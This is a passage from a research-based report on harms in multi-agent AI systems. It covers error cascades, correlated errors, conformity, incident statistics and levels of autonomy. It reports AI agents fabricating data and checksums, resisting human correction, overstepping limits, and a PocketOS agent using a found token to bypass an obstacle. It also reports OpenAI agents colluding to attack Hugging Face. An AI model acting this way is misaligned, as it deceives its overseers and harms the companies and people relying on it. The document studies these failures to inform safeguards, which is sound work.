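A marketplace operator can look for collusion by watching for prices that repeatedly rise together, and can suspend the agents involved. A single seller can't do this because it sees only its own agent's instructions and records. Honest sellers also raise prices together when their costs go up, so the operator could compare the increases with changes in wholesale prices and ask for the agents' records only where costs don't explain the increases.

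### Where no one is in charge

On the open internet, an agent may not know who it is dealing with, or even whether the other party is a person or an agent. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown party as possibly hostile, however cooperative it seems. They cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which a hidden adversary plays among cooperating agents. The deceiving agents won 70 percent of the games, although Werewolf is roughly balanced for competent human players. A company should therefore not rely on its agent to recognise a dishonest partner.

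The safest option is to give the agent a narrow job. A shop's public agent might use a product catalogue to answer questions but be unable to change prices or issue refunds. The other party could then gain little, whatever it said. This suits simple, frequent requests, but it gives up the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

An agent that has to buy from strangers needs more freedom. It can use voluntary systems that establish some trust, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. Agent Pay lets merchants and banks see that a purchase was made by an agent rather than the cardholder. This helps with disputes over who authorised a payment, but it doesn't show that the seller is honest. Reputation scores could help buyers judge a seller's honesty, but a group of agents can inflate each other's scores, and a seller with a bad record can return under a new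 name.

The company should also limit how much it can lose. A $200 limit for each new seller is not enough, because one fraudster could pose as fifty sellers and collect $10,000. The company also needs a limit on total spending with new sellers, which its bank can enforce without knowing who the sellers are.

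## Errors that spread from one agent to others

A misunderstanding at a handoff involves two agents, but its effects can spread well beyond them. In a cascade, other agents accept one agent's error as valid input and pass it on. The agent that recorded a $4,800 cleaning bill as $9,300 started a small cascade. A second agent paid the $9,300, and a third concluded that the contractor had doubled its prices. If a budgeting agent then used that conclusion to plan next year's spending, the error would spread to a document unrelated to invoices.

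Agents often fail to correct errors passed on by earlier agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the work. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose n agents each write one part of a report, each part contains an error with probability p, and a coordinator catches a share d of the errors before combining the parts. Each part then still contains an error with probability p(1 − d), and the whole report contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

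With five agents that each have a 10 percent error rate, about 41 percent of reports contain an error if nobody checks them. If the coordinator catches 80 percent of errors, the figure falls to about 10 percent.

The formula assumes that the agents err independently and equally often, that the coordinator is equally good at catching every error, and that the coordinator adds none of its own. If the coordinator added errors to 5 percent of reports, about 14 percent would contain an error instead of 10. The formula also assumes that the agents work in parallel. In a chain, where each agent builds on the previous agent's work, an early error can cause later ones.

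Whether the agents' errors are independent matters most. If the five agents always made errors together, only 10 percent of unchecked reports would contain an error, compared with 41 percent if their errors were independent. In the reports with errors, though, all five parts would be wrong, and a coordinator comparing them might not notice because they would be consistent with each other.

### False consensus

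A company may ask several agents to check the same thing and accept the majority answer. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question and are wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always err together, the majority is wrong in 10 percent of cases, so the company gains nothing by paying for the two extra checks. False consensus occurs when agents agree on a wrong answer and their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

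Real agents fall between these extremes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with nine agents that usually err independently but sometimes suffer a shared failure that changes the error rate for all of them. For example, each agent might be wrong 10 percent of the time in ordinary cases, but 90 percent of the time in the 5 percent of cases that involve a misleading document. A majority of three agents would then be wrong about 7.5 percent of the time, and a majority of nine about 5.1 percent. Adding more agents would barely help, because nearly all of them fail in the same 5 percent of cases. When all nine agreed, they would still be wrong about one time in twenty.

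*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a more general formula. Suppose N agents are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between them, from 0 if they are right or wrong independently to 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the share of agents that are right is p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ), the same as for N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. If ρ is 0.5, nine agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more agents never raises that number above two.

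### How often models make the same mistake

Correlations of that size occur in practice. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how to settle bets on real events. GPT-4o's errors had a correlation of 0.53 with a Llama model's and 0.58 with a DeepSeek model's, and GPT-4o was the most independent of the three. Each model was right about 82 percent of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time, but the actual vote was right less often.

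These models came from three different developers. They typically failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Agents with different models can therefore make the same mistakes if they read the same bad source. This risk is in addition to shared-model risk, the chance that agents built on the same or similar models make the same mistakes.

Using similar models makes shared errors more likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, so replacing old models with better ones may reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike. According to Reid and colleagues, the study covered more than 350 models, and when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same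 wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If models picked at random among three wrong options, the figure would be 33 percent.

Different models may sometimes choose the same wrong answer because it is more plausible than the other wrong answers. Whatever the reason, a majority vote fails when most of the models choose it.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one. The vote's poor result was due partly to shared errors and partly to counting weaker models' votes the same as stronger ones'. A company that can test models on its own questions may do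 better to use the best one than to poll them all.

### Agents that yield to a majority

False consensus can also form while agents discuss a question. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and this can make an agent adopt an answer just because other agents have given it. Reid and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who found substantial conformity in a range of leading models, and Zhu and colleagues, who found that a model's confidence in its first answer was strongly related to whether it later conformed. Each agent that switches enlarges the majority that the next agent sees, which can lead to more conformity.

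Suppose three checkers would make independent errors if they worked separately, but the second and third see the first one's answer and always repeat it. The group is then wrong whenever the first checker is, which is 10 percent of the time, so the extra checkers add no benefit, even if all three use different models. If they repeated the first answer only sometimes, part of the benefit would be lost.

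An agent that grades other agents' work may approve an error because it would have made the same one, or because it tends to agree with whatever it receives.

### When a team does better than one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the structure of a team of agents matters. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every structure had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

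In an independent team, three agents worked separately and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent divided the work among three others and checked what they returned. The researchers also tested teams that debated and a hybrid of the two. The table gives average success rates for a single agent and for the first two kinds of team. Some are calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report.

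| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | about 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | about 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Software engineering | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 28% |

In financial analysis, the centralised team's success rate was 80.8 percent higher than the single agent's, because the work was easy to divide. One agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of steps before it had searched widely enough.

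The game required agents to craft items in the right order. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps. The team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Their messages used up computing budget that the task needed. The independent team's success rate was 70 percent lower than the single agent's.

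These losses are partly due to the fixed budget, and a company willing to pay for more computing might lose less. The software and command-line results are also uncertain, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks. The average success rate across the six benchmarks was about 46 percent for one agent, 38 percent for the independent team and 44 percent for the centralised team. Adding a coordinator recovered most of what the independent team had lost, but one agent still did slightly better on average.

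The study's most robust finding is that adding agents helps less as the single agent gets better. The benefit tends to disappear once one agent can complete about 45 percent of the tasks. In one exception, the debating team improved slightly on office tasks, where one agent already completed 63 percent. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the threshold may not hold for current ones.

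### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 mean

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The single agents already failed at more than half of the tasks, so the factor of 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often.

The 2026 revision of the paper reports that a team's failure rate is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The factors 17.2 and 4.4 are a separate measure, based on an analysis of the traces, that estimates the extra work resulting from coordination failures. They are not multiples of the total work, since independent teams needed only 58 percent more turns than a single agent.

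The paper's wording is easy to misread. Its introduction states that independent systems "amplify trace-level errors 17.2×" as individual mistakes cascade to the final output. But in the statistical analysis, the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance by itself once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination. The 17.2× figure is not a sound basis for estimating how many errors a team of agents will make.

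The study's factual error rates are more useful for this purpose. Teams whose agents checked one another's work had error rates 22.7 percent lower on average than a single agent's, and 31.4 percent lower in financial analysis, where figures are easier to verify. Teams whose agents worked independently had error rates 4.6 percent higher than a single agent's.

These figures suggest that it is optimistic to assume a coordinator catches 80 percent of errors. If the true share were 22.7 percent, an error would survive in about 33 percent of five-agent reports, compared with 41 percent without a coordinator. This estimate is rough because the researchers compared whole teams with single agents and did not count the errors each coordinator caught.

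### The contact list that never existed

The best-documented case of a false claim spreading among agents comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage's AI Digest project. Agents from several companies share a group chat and files, and each has its own computer, email account and memory. In May 2025 they began organising an event for 100 people to celebrate a story they had written.

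By June, the four agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* says that o3, which had already made up a budget and a phone, invented a mailing list of 93 people. o3 then told Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", using the title of the story.

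All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet's version also included three event venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets.

A language model's summary in AI Digest's timeline *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* adds that o3 reported checksums for files that were not there. A checksum is a code computed from a file's contents, so reporting one looks like strong proof that somebody has opened the file. The summary is labeled as possibly inaccurate, and the checksums do not appear in the recap.

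AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* puts the wasted time at more than eight hours, or about four days of work for each agent, since the agents ran for two hours a day. The event still took place on 18 June, with 23 guests. Reid and colleagues report that the organisers eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading invented information. According to AI Digest, o3 left on 30 November 2025, more than five months after the event.

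### Why mixing models did not help

The four agents ran on models from three developers, but this did not protect them from the error. Using different models makes a vote more reliable when each agent examines the evidence separately, because different models are less likely to make the same mistake. In the AI Village, only o3 made the original mistake. The others never considered independently whether a list existed. They received the claim from another agent, and a file later appeared whose name seemed to confirm it.

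The agents' failed searches could not disprove the claim that the list existed, because a search would find nothing whether the list was lost or had never existed. The agents had also recorded the list in their memories, so each new session began with notes that it was real. They then had to weigh a person's correction in the chat against all of those notes.

AI Digest blames "sycophantic agreement" for the spread, while Reid and colleagues put more weight on the empty file and the agents' memories. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has published a repeat of the episode without the file or the memories, so it is unknown which mattered most. Most of the harm came from the agents resisting correction for four days. Reid and colleagues point out that existing tests measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer, but not how strongly it then resists correction.

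Behavior can also spread from one agent to another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another during a test in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Why the cause is hard to trace

Suppose a manager wants to know why next year's budget doubles the cost of cleaning. The budgeting agent's log shows that the figure came from the agent that tracks prices, and that agent's log shows that it used the shared invoice record. If this record keeps only the latest value and not who entered it, the manager cannot trace the figure any further. The same is true if several agents use one account, because the log cannot show which of them acted.

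Even a complete log may not show a single cause. The first agent entered the wrong total, the second paid without seeing the invoice, and the company let the word "checked" mean two different things. Changing any one of these might have prevented the harm. Reid and colleagues note that in other cases every step is reasonable and only their combination causes harm, so an investigator can attribute it only to the group as a whole.

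As with the PocketOS deletion, testing a suspected cause takes many reruns with one step changed. If a failure occurs in 50 percent of runs and the change reduces this to 30 percent, it takes about 90 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The reruns also need a copy of every system the agents used, so that the agents don't make a real payment to the contractor in each run.

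The agents' written reasoning can provide clues, but it does not always match what led to an action, and it is spread over many logs. To trace one wrong figure, a person may have to read what each agent received, how it interpreted that, and what it passed on.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Somebody should check the final result against the original request. In the AI Village, this would have meant asking how many real people the agents had invited rather than whether they had found the list. The evidence for such a check is indirect. Incomplete or missing checks account for about a quarter of the failures that Cemri and colleagues classified, and Kim and colleagues found fewer factual errors in teams that checked their work, but neither study tested a final check by itself. A final check also comes after most of the work is done, and Barrak's finding about flawed plans suggests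 checking the plan too, before other agents build on it.

The checker needs evidence that does not come from the agents it is checking, such as the contractor's invoice instead of the shared record.

Recording the origins of shared files would help. The file system can store who created each file, when, and from what source, and the harness can show this whenever an agent opens the file. Sonnet's file would then have carried a note that an agent had created it empty, with no source. Reid and colleagues recommend this based on the AI Village case, not an experiment. An agent might ignore the note, as those agents ignored people, so the harness should also keep unsourced claims out of the agents' long-term memory. This would sometimes exclude true but undocumented information.

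In blind voting, each agent answers before seeing the others' answers. This method follows directly from the research on conformity and requires almost no extra resources. Reid and colleagues also list prompts that reduce conformity, such as one instructing an added agent to argue against the majority. Neither method helps if all the agents share the same error from the start.

Another proposal is to shorten the discussion history so that repeated claims have less influence. In the AI Village, however, this might have removed people's corrections and left the false notes in memory.

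The way a system passes on votes also affects its error rate. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* compares a supervisor who receives nine agents' votes directly with one who hears from three team leaders. If the agents err independently 10 percent of the time, the majority of nine direct votes is wrong in about 0.09 percent of cases. If each leader passes on only the majority view of three agents, the figure rises to about 0.23 percent. Leaders can avoid this increase by reporting the number of votes on each side. The counts also show the company when agents disagree, which is a reason to have a person look at the case.

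There is more evidence on using varied models, but it is mixed. Models from different developers agree on wrong answers less often, which favours mixing them in a vote, but the three models that settled bets still had strongly correlated errors. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while debating teams scored 2 points higher. Most of these teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same developer, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether equally good models from different developers would catch each other's errors. Giving agents different sources may matter as much as giving them different models.

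*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* proposes correcting shared errors by examining the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting answers. One agent with a sound argument could then outweigh fourteen that chose the same tempting but wrong answer. But an auditing agent can make the same error, so its verdict is not independent proof.

A company can roll the agents back to a state from before the error. The recovery of Replit's deleted database shows that rollback can work for stored data, but Reid and colleagues cite no measurements for groups of agents. The company has to restore the shared files and all the agents' memories together. Deleting Sonnet's file but leaving one agent's notes about the list could have let that agent start the search again.

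Investigating a cascade depends on complete logs, although they do not prevent one. Reid and colleagues recommend recording every action, message and intermediate result under a separate identity for each running copy of an agent. They also suggest recording how each agent interpreted what it received, which would show where an agent first treated a guess as fact. They note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of actions. Such logs can contain customers' private details, so the company must restrict who may read them.

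A company can test its safeguards by planting errors, as it can with human reviewers. Reid and colleagues advise doing this with the whole system in a test environment, for example by corrupting one agent's output and checking whether the other agents contain the error or amplify it. Suppose a company plants 50 wrong figures and the coordinator catches 40. The coordinator's true catch rate is then probably between about two-thirds and nine-tenths. This estimate is a far better basis for the cascade formula than an assumed 80 percent. The planted errors should include some that several agents are likely to share, such as those caused by a misleading document that all of them read.

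## How common and how serious these harms are

A company can plant errors to learn how often its own agents and clerks miss them, but estimating how often agents do harm across all workplaces is much harder. Three kinds of evidence are relevant. Reported incidents prove that a harm can happen. Forecast scenarios suggest harms that may develop too slowly or privately to make the news, such as a loss of skill. Measurements of agents in use can give a rate of harm because they also count the work that goes well.

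### Incidents that became public

Wang and colleagues drew the 695 incidents they analysed from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which collect press reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. In June 2026 the databases held 3,754 records between them. The researchers found 950 candidates by searching for the names of agent products, for the label "agentic", and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They excluded 135 that did not involve an agent, 52 in which no failure or harm occurred, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

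The search missed some relevant incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not selected, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the databases contain about 230 more, so the 695 incidents are probably about three-quarters of the relevant ones.

The study sorts the incidents into twelve kinds of failure, and one incident can involve several. The percentages in the table are shares of the 453 incidents at low autonomy and of the 242 at high autonomy.

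| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked for | 261 | 38% | 38% |
| People cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 41% | 17% |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 25% | 16% |
| People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 14% | 10% |
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 10% | 15% |
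| Nobody has time to stop a visible failure | 60 | 1% | 22% |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 9% | 5% |
| The user becomes dependent on the agent | 54 | 11% | 2% |
| Permission for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 4% | 12% |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 6% | 7% |
| The people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 5% | 8% |
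| The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 4% | 8% |

Going beyond the request is equally common at low and high autonomy, while having no time to react is mostly a problem at high autonomy. No failure was unique to high autonomy, but the researchers acknowledge that this is partly because they developed their list from a collection in which two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products rather than higher autonomy.

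These counts do not show how common the failures are at work. Low-autonomy products such as chatbots and voice assistants have had many users for years, which alone could explain why they account for more incidents. Many of the incidents happened outside work, including people becoming attached to companion chatbots and a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot. Wang and colleagues caution that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. Failures that a company caught internally rarely appear in them.

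### Real harm and demonstrated weaknesses

Some collections also include weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone suffered harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates these from attacks and failures in actual use. Of its 487 records, 184 (38 percent) involve real harm. Real harm occurred in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations by researchers, but in 179 of the 202 attacks and failures in actual use. The 38 percent therefore depends mainly on how many researchers' findings the registry contains.

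Counting researchers' findings together with events in actual use can make autonomy look more dangerous than the data support. Among the registry's records of actions by generative AI systems, real harm occurred in 8 percent of those about simple assistants and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous systems. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records are researchers' findings, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. Without these findings, real harm occurred in 6 of 7 assistant records and 30 of 33 records for fully autonomous systems, so the gap almost disappears. Both shares are high because events in actual use usually become public only after they have done harm.

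Kumar and colleagues disclose that they work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they warn against using the registry to estimate risk. Counts from security vendors often come with less explanation. For example, Cyera, which sells a product called Agent Guardian, advertises 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Such a list is best used as a set of leads to check against the affected company's own account of each case.

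Incident reports often contain errors that can be corrected by checking the original accounts. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to compare 253 reported incidents with the most detailed sources available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources, including the reported loss of the Swedish television season.

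The study found that 72 of the incidents it examined further had caused harm in actual use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32 incidents), and the most common cause was an action on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23 incidents). Of the 89 weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated, 88 involved an attacker, so a company that prepares only for the attacks in security research would overlook most of the harm on record. However, attacks are probably undercounted, because a successful data theft may never be discovered, while a deleted database is hard to miss.

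### What rebuilding an incident can measure

Wang, Alam and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline to test their causes. Each rebuild contained the hazard given as the cause in the original report, and nearly all had a matching version without it. In the Replit case, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the live database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with this hazard and in none of the 15 runs without it. Across all the rebuilds, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of runs without it.

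This is good evidence that the hazards mattered, but the 25 percent rate of harm applies only to tasks that contain such a hazard. Every incident run in the experiment contained one, whereas most real tasks may contain none. If one task in 1,000 contains such a hazard and the agent causes harm in 25 percent of those tasks, harm occurs in one task in 4,000. The experiment did not measure how often the hazard occurs in real work, so a company would have to find that out for itself.

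Incident reports also go out of date. In 51 of the 108 rebuilds (some incidents had more than one), none of the five current models ever caused the reported harm. Older or weaker models caused it in 23 of those 51 with the rebuild unchanged, including one that recreated a $441,000 transfer from a digital wallet.

A single trial is not enough to show that an agent is safe, because the agent may cause damage in one run and not in the next. If an agent causes damage in 5 percent of runs, one trial will miss the problem 95 percent of the time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested agents repeatedly for this reason, but it cautions that its results do not establish how common damage is in the tasks that deployed agents perform.

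### Forecasts from job descriptions

Incident records are poor evidence of harms that develop slowly, so La Malfa and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to generate risk scenarios. They gave it descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from an American government database and asked for up to five risks per task. The model produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each by severity and as either automation or augmentation. The researchers combined these with real cases to develop a taxonomy of 15 categories and 44 subcategories. The table shows seven of the categories.

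| Category | Share of scenarios | Under augmentation | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 30.6% | 69% | 88% |
| Loss of capability | 21.3% | 97% | 21% |
| Operational failures | 8.9% | 17% | 60% |
| Reputational harm | 6.2% | 28% | 55% |
| Financial losses | 5.8% | 9% | 70% |
| Physical harm | 5.6% | 32% | 91% |
| Psychological and social harm | 4.1% | 88% | 25% |

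Most erroneous actions, such as misreading data or giving wrong advice, arise under augmentation, where a person acts on the agent's mistake. The other forecast harms fall mainly on workers under augmentation and on the organisation under automation. Some of these differences follow from the definitions. For example, 99 percent of the scenarios about lost jobs involve automation, since a worker can hardly lose her job to an agent that only assists her.

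La Malfa and colleagues say that the shares do not estimate how often these harms occur. The model wrote roughly four scenarios per task regardless of how often people do the task, and a rare risk counted as much as a daily one. The model was also prompted to consider how people interact with agents, which invites a scenario about lost skills for almost any job. It wrote 1,782 scenarios about lost skills, nearly one per task.

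A different model might have produced different shares. Only 57 of gpt-4o-mini's scenarios (0.7 percent) concern fabricated information, although invented articles and references are prominent in real incidents. None fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category the researchers created from real cases.

The workers' ratings do not show how common these harms are. Forty-five workers in ten occupations gave 450 ratings, but workers in the same occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so the ratings covered only about 100 of the 8,356. The average plausibility score was 4.03 out of 5, but a plausible event, such as a server room fire, can still be rare.

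The taxonomy is more useful than the percentages because a manager can go through its categories before introducing an agent and ask how each harm could arise in a particular job. In a test, 26 workers found it slightly easier to use than a taxonomy for generative AI in general, rating it 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.46.

### Rates measured in use

Estimating how often harm occurs requires observing ordinary work, including tasks that end well. AI developers are well placed to do this. Anthropic analyzed nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and the results are reassuring. It found that 73 percent of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8 percent were irreversible.

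These figures measure how exposed companies are to harm, not how much harm occurs. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated. The data also come from one developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounted for nearly half the actions.

A rate per action can also look much lower than a rate per task. If a task takes 50 actions and the 0.8 percent of actions that are irreversible are spread evenly, about a third of tasks include at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer systems, shows a similar gap. Reviewers flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16 percent) as risky, but these occurred in 16 of 515 trials (about 3 percent). Most of the flags (22) were for probing the test's scoring software, and only 3 were for destructive file operations.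 A company comparing products therefore needs to know what counts as harm in each rate and whether the rate is per action or per task.

OpenAI reported that it monitored tens of millions of its own staff's coding agent sessions over five months and that none triggered the highest severity level, according to IT Brief Australia. If there were ten million sessions and the monitor would have caught every such case, the true rate is very probably below one in three million. This is strong evidence that the worst failures are rare in this kind of work, although it depends on OpenAI's monitor and its definition of severity. It does not show how often lesser harms occurred or how OpenAI's agents behave in other settings, such as the security test in which they attacked Hugging Face.

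### Do agents make more mistakes than people?

Amazon said after the Kiro outage that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The claim deserves to be taken seriously because people also delete live databases, pay bills twice and send files to the wrong address, and newspapers seldom report it. Newspapers are more likely to report the same mistakes when an agent makes them, so a collection of reported incidents will make agents look worse than people even if their error rates are equal.

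The incident collections cannot establish whether agents cause more harm than people because they contain no human error rate for the same work. Two studies of live work provide better evidence. In Alibaba's experiment, customers rated the agent's chats much lower than those that workers handled alone. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as AI wrote more of the code. But neither study compared the harm that agents and people caused when doing the same tasks with the same permissions.

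A company could compare how often clerks and an AI agent make harmful payment errors by randomly assigning invoices to each and having someone who doesn't know who handled them check the payments. Because serious errors are rare, the test would need many invoices. Suppose clerks make a harmful error in one invoice out of 1,000 and the agent does so in two out of 1,000. The company would need about 23,500 invoices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. An office that receives 40 invoices a day would take about four and a half years to collect that many, so only a large company, or several companies pooling their data, could run such a test.

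An AI agent and a clerk with the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm. If the agent makes ten times as many payments, it also makes ten times as many errors, and if those errors share a cause, they may affect hundreds of payments before anyone notices. But an agent that makes more errors and handles only small payments may cost the company less than a clerk who occasionally misdirects a large one. A fair comparison should therefore include the total loss and how much the company recovered, as well as the number of errors.

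### What better records would contain

Incident databases omit much of what an employer needs to know. Wang and colleagues list five missing fields: how autonomously the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval point, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. In the case of the overpaid cleaning contractor, a record with these fields would show that the agent paid without approval because the amount was below $10,000, that recovering the money depended on the contractor, and that the company bore the loss in the meantime.

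Adding fields to a database is not enough, because press reports often lack the information to fill them. For 390 of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources do not establish whether safeguards worked. They do not establish what access the agent's tools had in any of the records. The registry also has too little information on financial losses to estimate a total. It gives one record to each event or campaign regardless of how many people were harmed, so a complete count would still be a poor measure of severity. If 99 errors cost $50 each and one costs $500,000, that one accounts for 99 percent of the loss.

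The companies that run the agents are more likely to have these details in their logs. Requiring them to report serious incidents would reveal some cases they now keep private, but it would also affect which cases appear. Kumar and colleagues note that a public database of data breaches carries a warning that legal requirements skew its contents, and the same could happen if a law covered only some industries or kinds of harm. Companies might also describe incidents narrowly to avoid blame.

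Aviation offers a voluntary alternative to mandatory reporting. Pilots and others can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which merges several reports of the same event into one. This could work for AI agents too, especially for near misses such as a deletion that someone cancelled in time. But NASA warns that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur. To make such estimates possible for agents, companies would also have to report how much work their agents did, whether the scheme was mandatory or voluntary.

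Wang, Alam and their co-authors counted 63 incidents that met their criteria in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, about 2.6 times as many per month. If agents did five times as much work per month in 2026, incidents per task fell by about half, but if they did only twice as much, incidents per task rose. Companies should therefore report the number of tasks alongside the number of incidents, with separate figures for actions such as payments and deletions.

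Good incident records can help prevent harm even before anyone knows how often it occurs. Wang, Alam and colleagues used the causes of reported incidents to write warnings that appeared after each tool's output, for example that running the tests would erase the live database. The warnings reduced harm for all five models. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 2 percent of runs. When a note of the same length did not mention the hazard, harm occurred in 83 to 98 percent of runs. Writing a useful warning requires knowing about the hazard, which a company can learn from a detailed account of another company's accident.

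## Deciding how much autonomy to allow, and what the law requires

A warning about a known hazard makes an agent safer, but a company still has to decide how much the agent may do before a person gets involved. Some researchers want a fixed upper limit on autonomy. Others would give an agent more autonomy as it builds a record of good work, and a third group doubts that lowering autonomy prevents as much harm as companies expect. Few laws address the question directly, and the main European duties for employers do not start until December 2027.

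### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user keeps. The table follows the short descriptions in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and adds an example of an agent that handles invoices.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on demand | The clerk asks the agent to read one bill |
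| 2 | Collaborator | The agent can do tasks with several steps by itself | The clerk and the agent share the morning's bills |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent takes the lead in planning and doing the work | The agent handles the batch and asks the clerk about disputed bills |
| 4 | Approver | The agent needs the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve | The agent pays the bills and asks for help if the bank rejects its login |
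| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions | The clerk reads a summary on Friday |

An approver at level 4 does not approve every payment. A level 4 arrangement would not have made the PocketOS agent stop and ask, because the agent found a token and used it to get past the obstacle it had met.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so an employer can move the same agent from level 5 to level 2. Their scale doesn't cover what the agent can access, so the employer should record the agent's permissions along with its level.

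### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as people give up more control. They reviewed agent products, industry surveys and earlier research, and asked whether more autonomy brings more risk, more benefit or both for each of 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy, while for efficiency and helpfulness, more autonomy could bring benefit or risk. They found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit.

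Their argument depends on the difference between agents that run only developers' code and agents that write their own. If an agent can only choose among functions that developers wrote, the developers can block dangerous ones, such as a function that sends data to outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may do things no developer foresaw. It could also get around a safeguard, and each new permission gives it more ways to do so.

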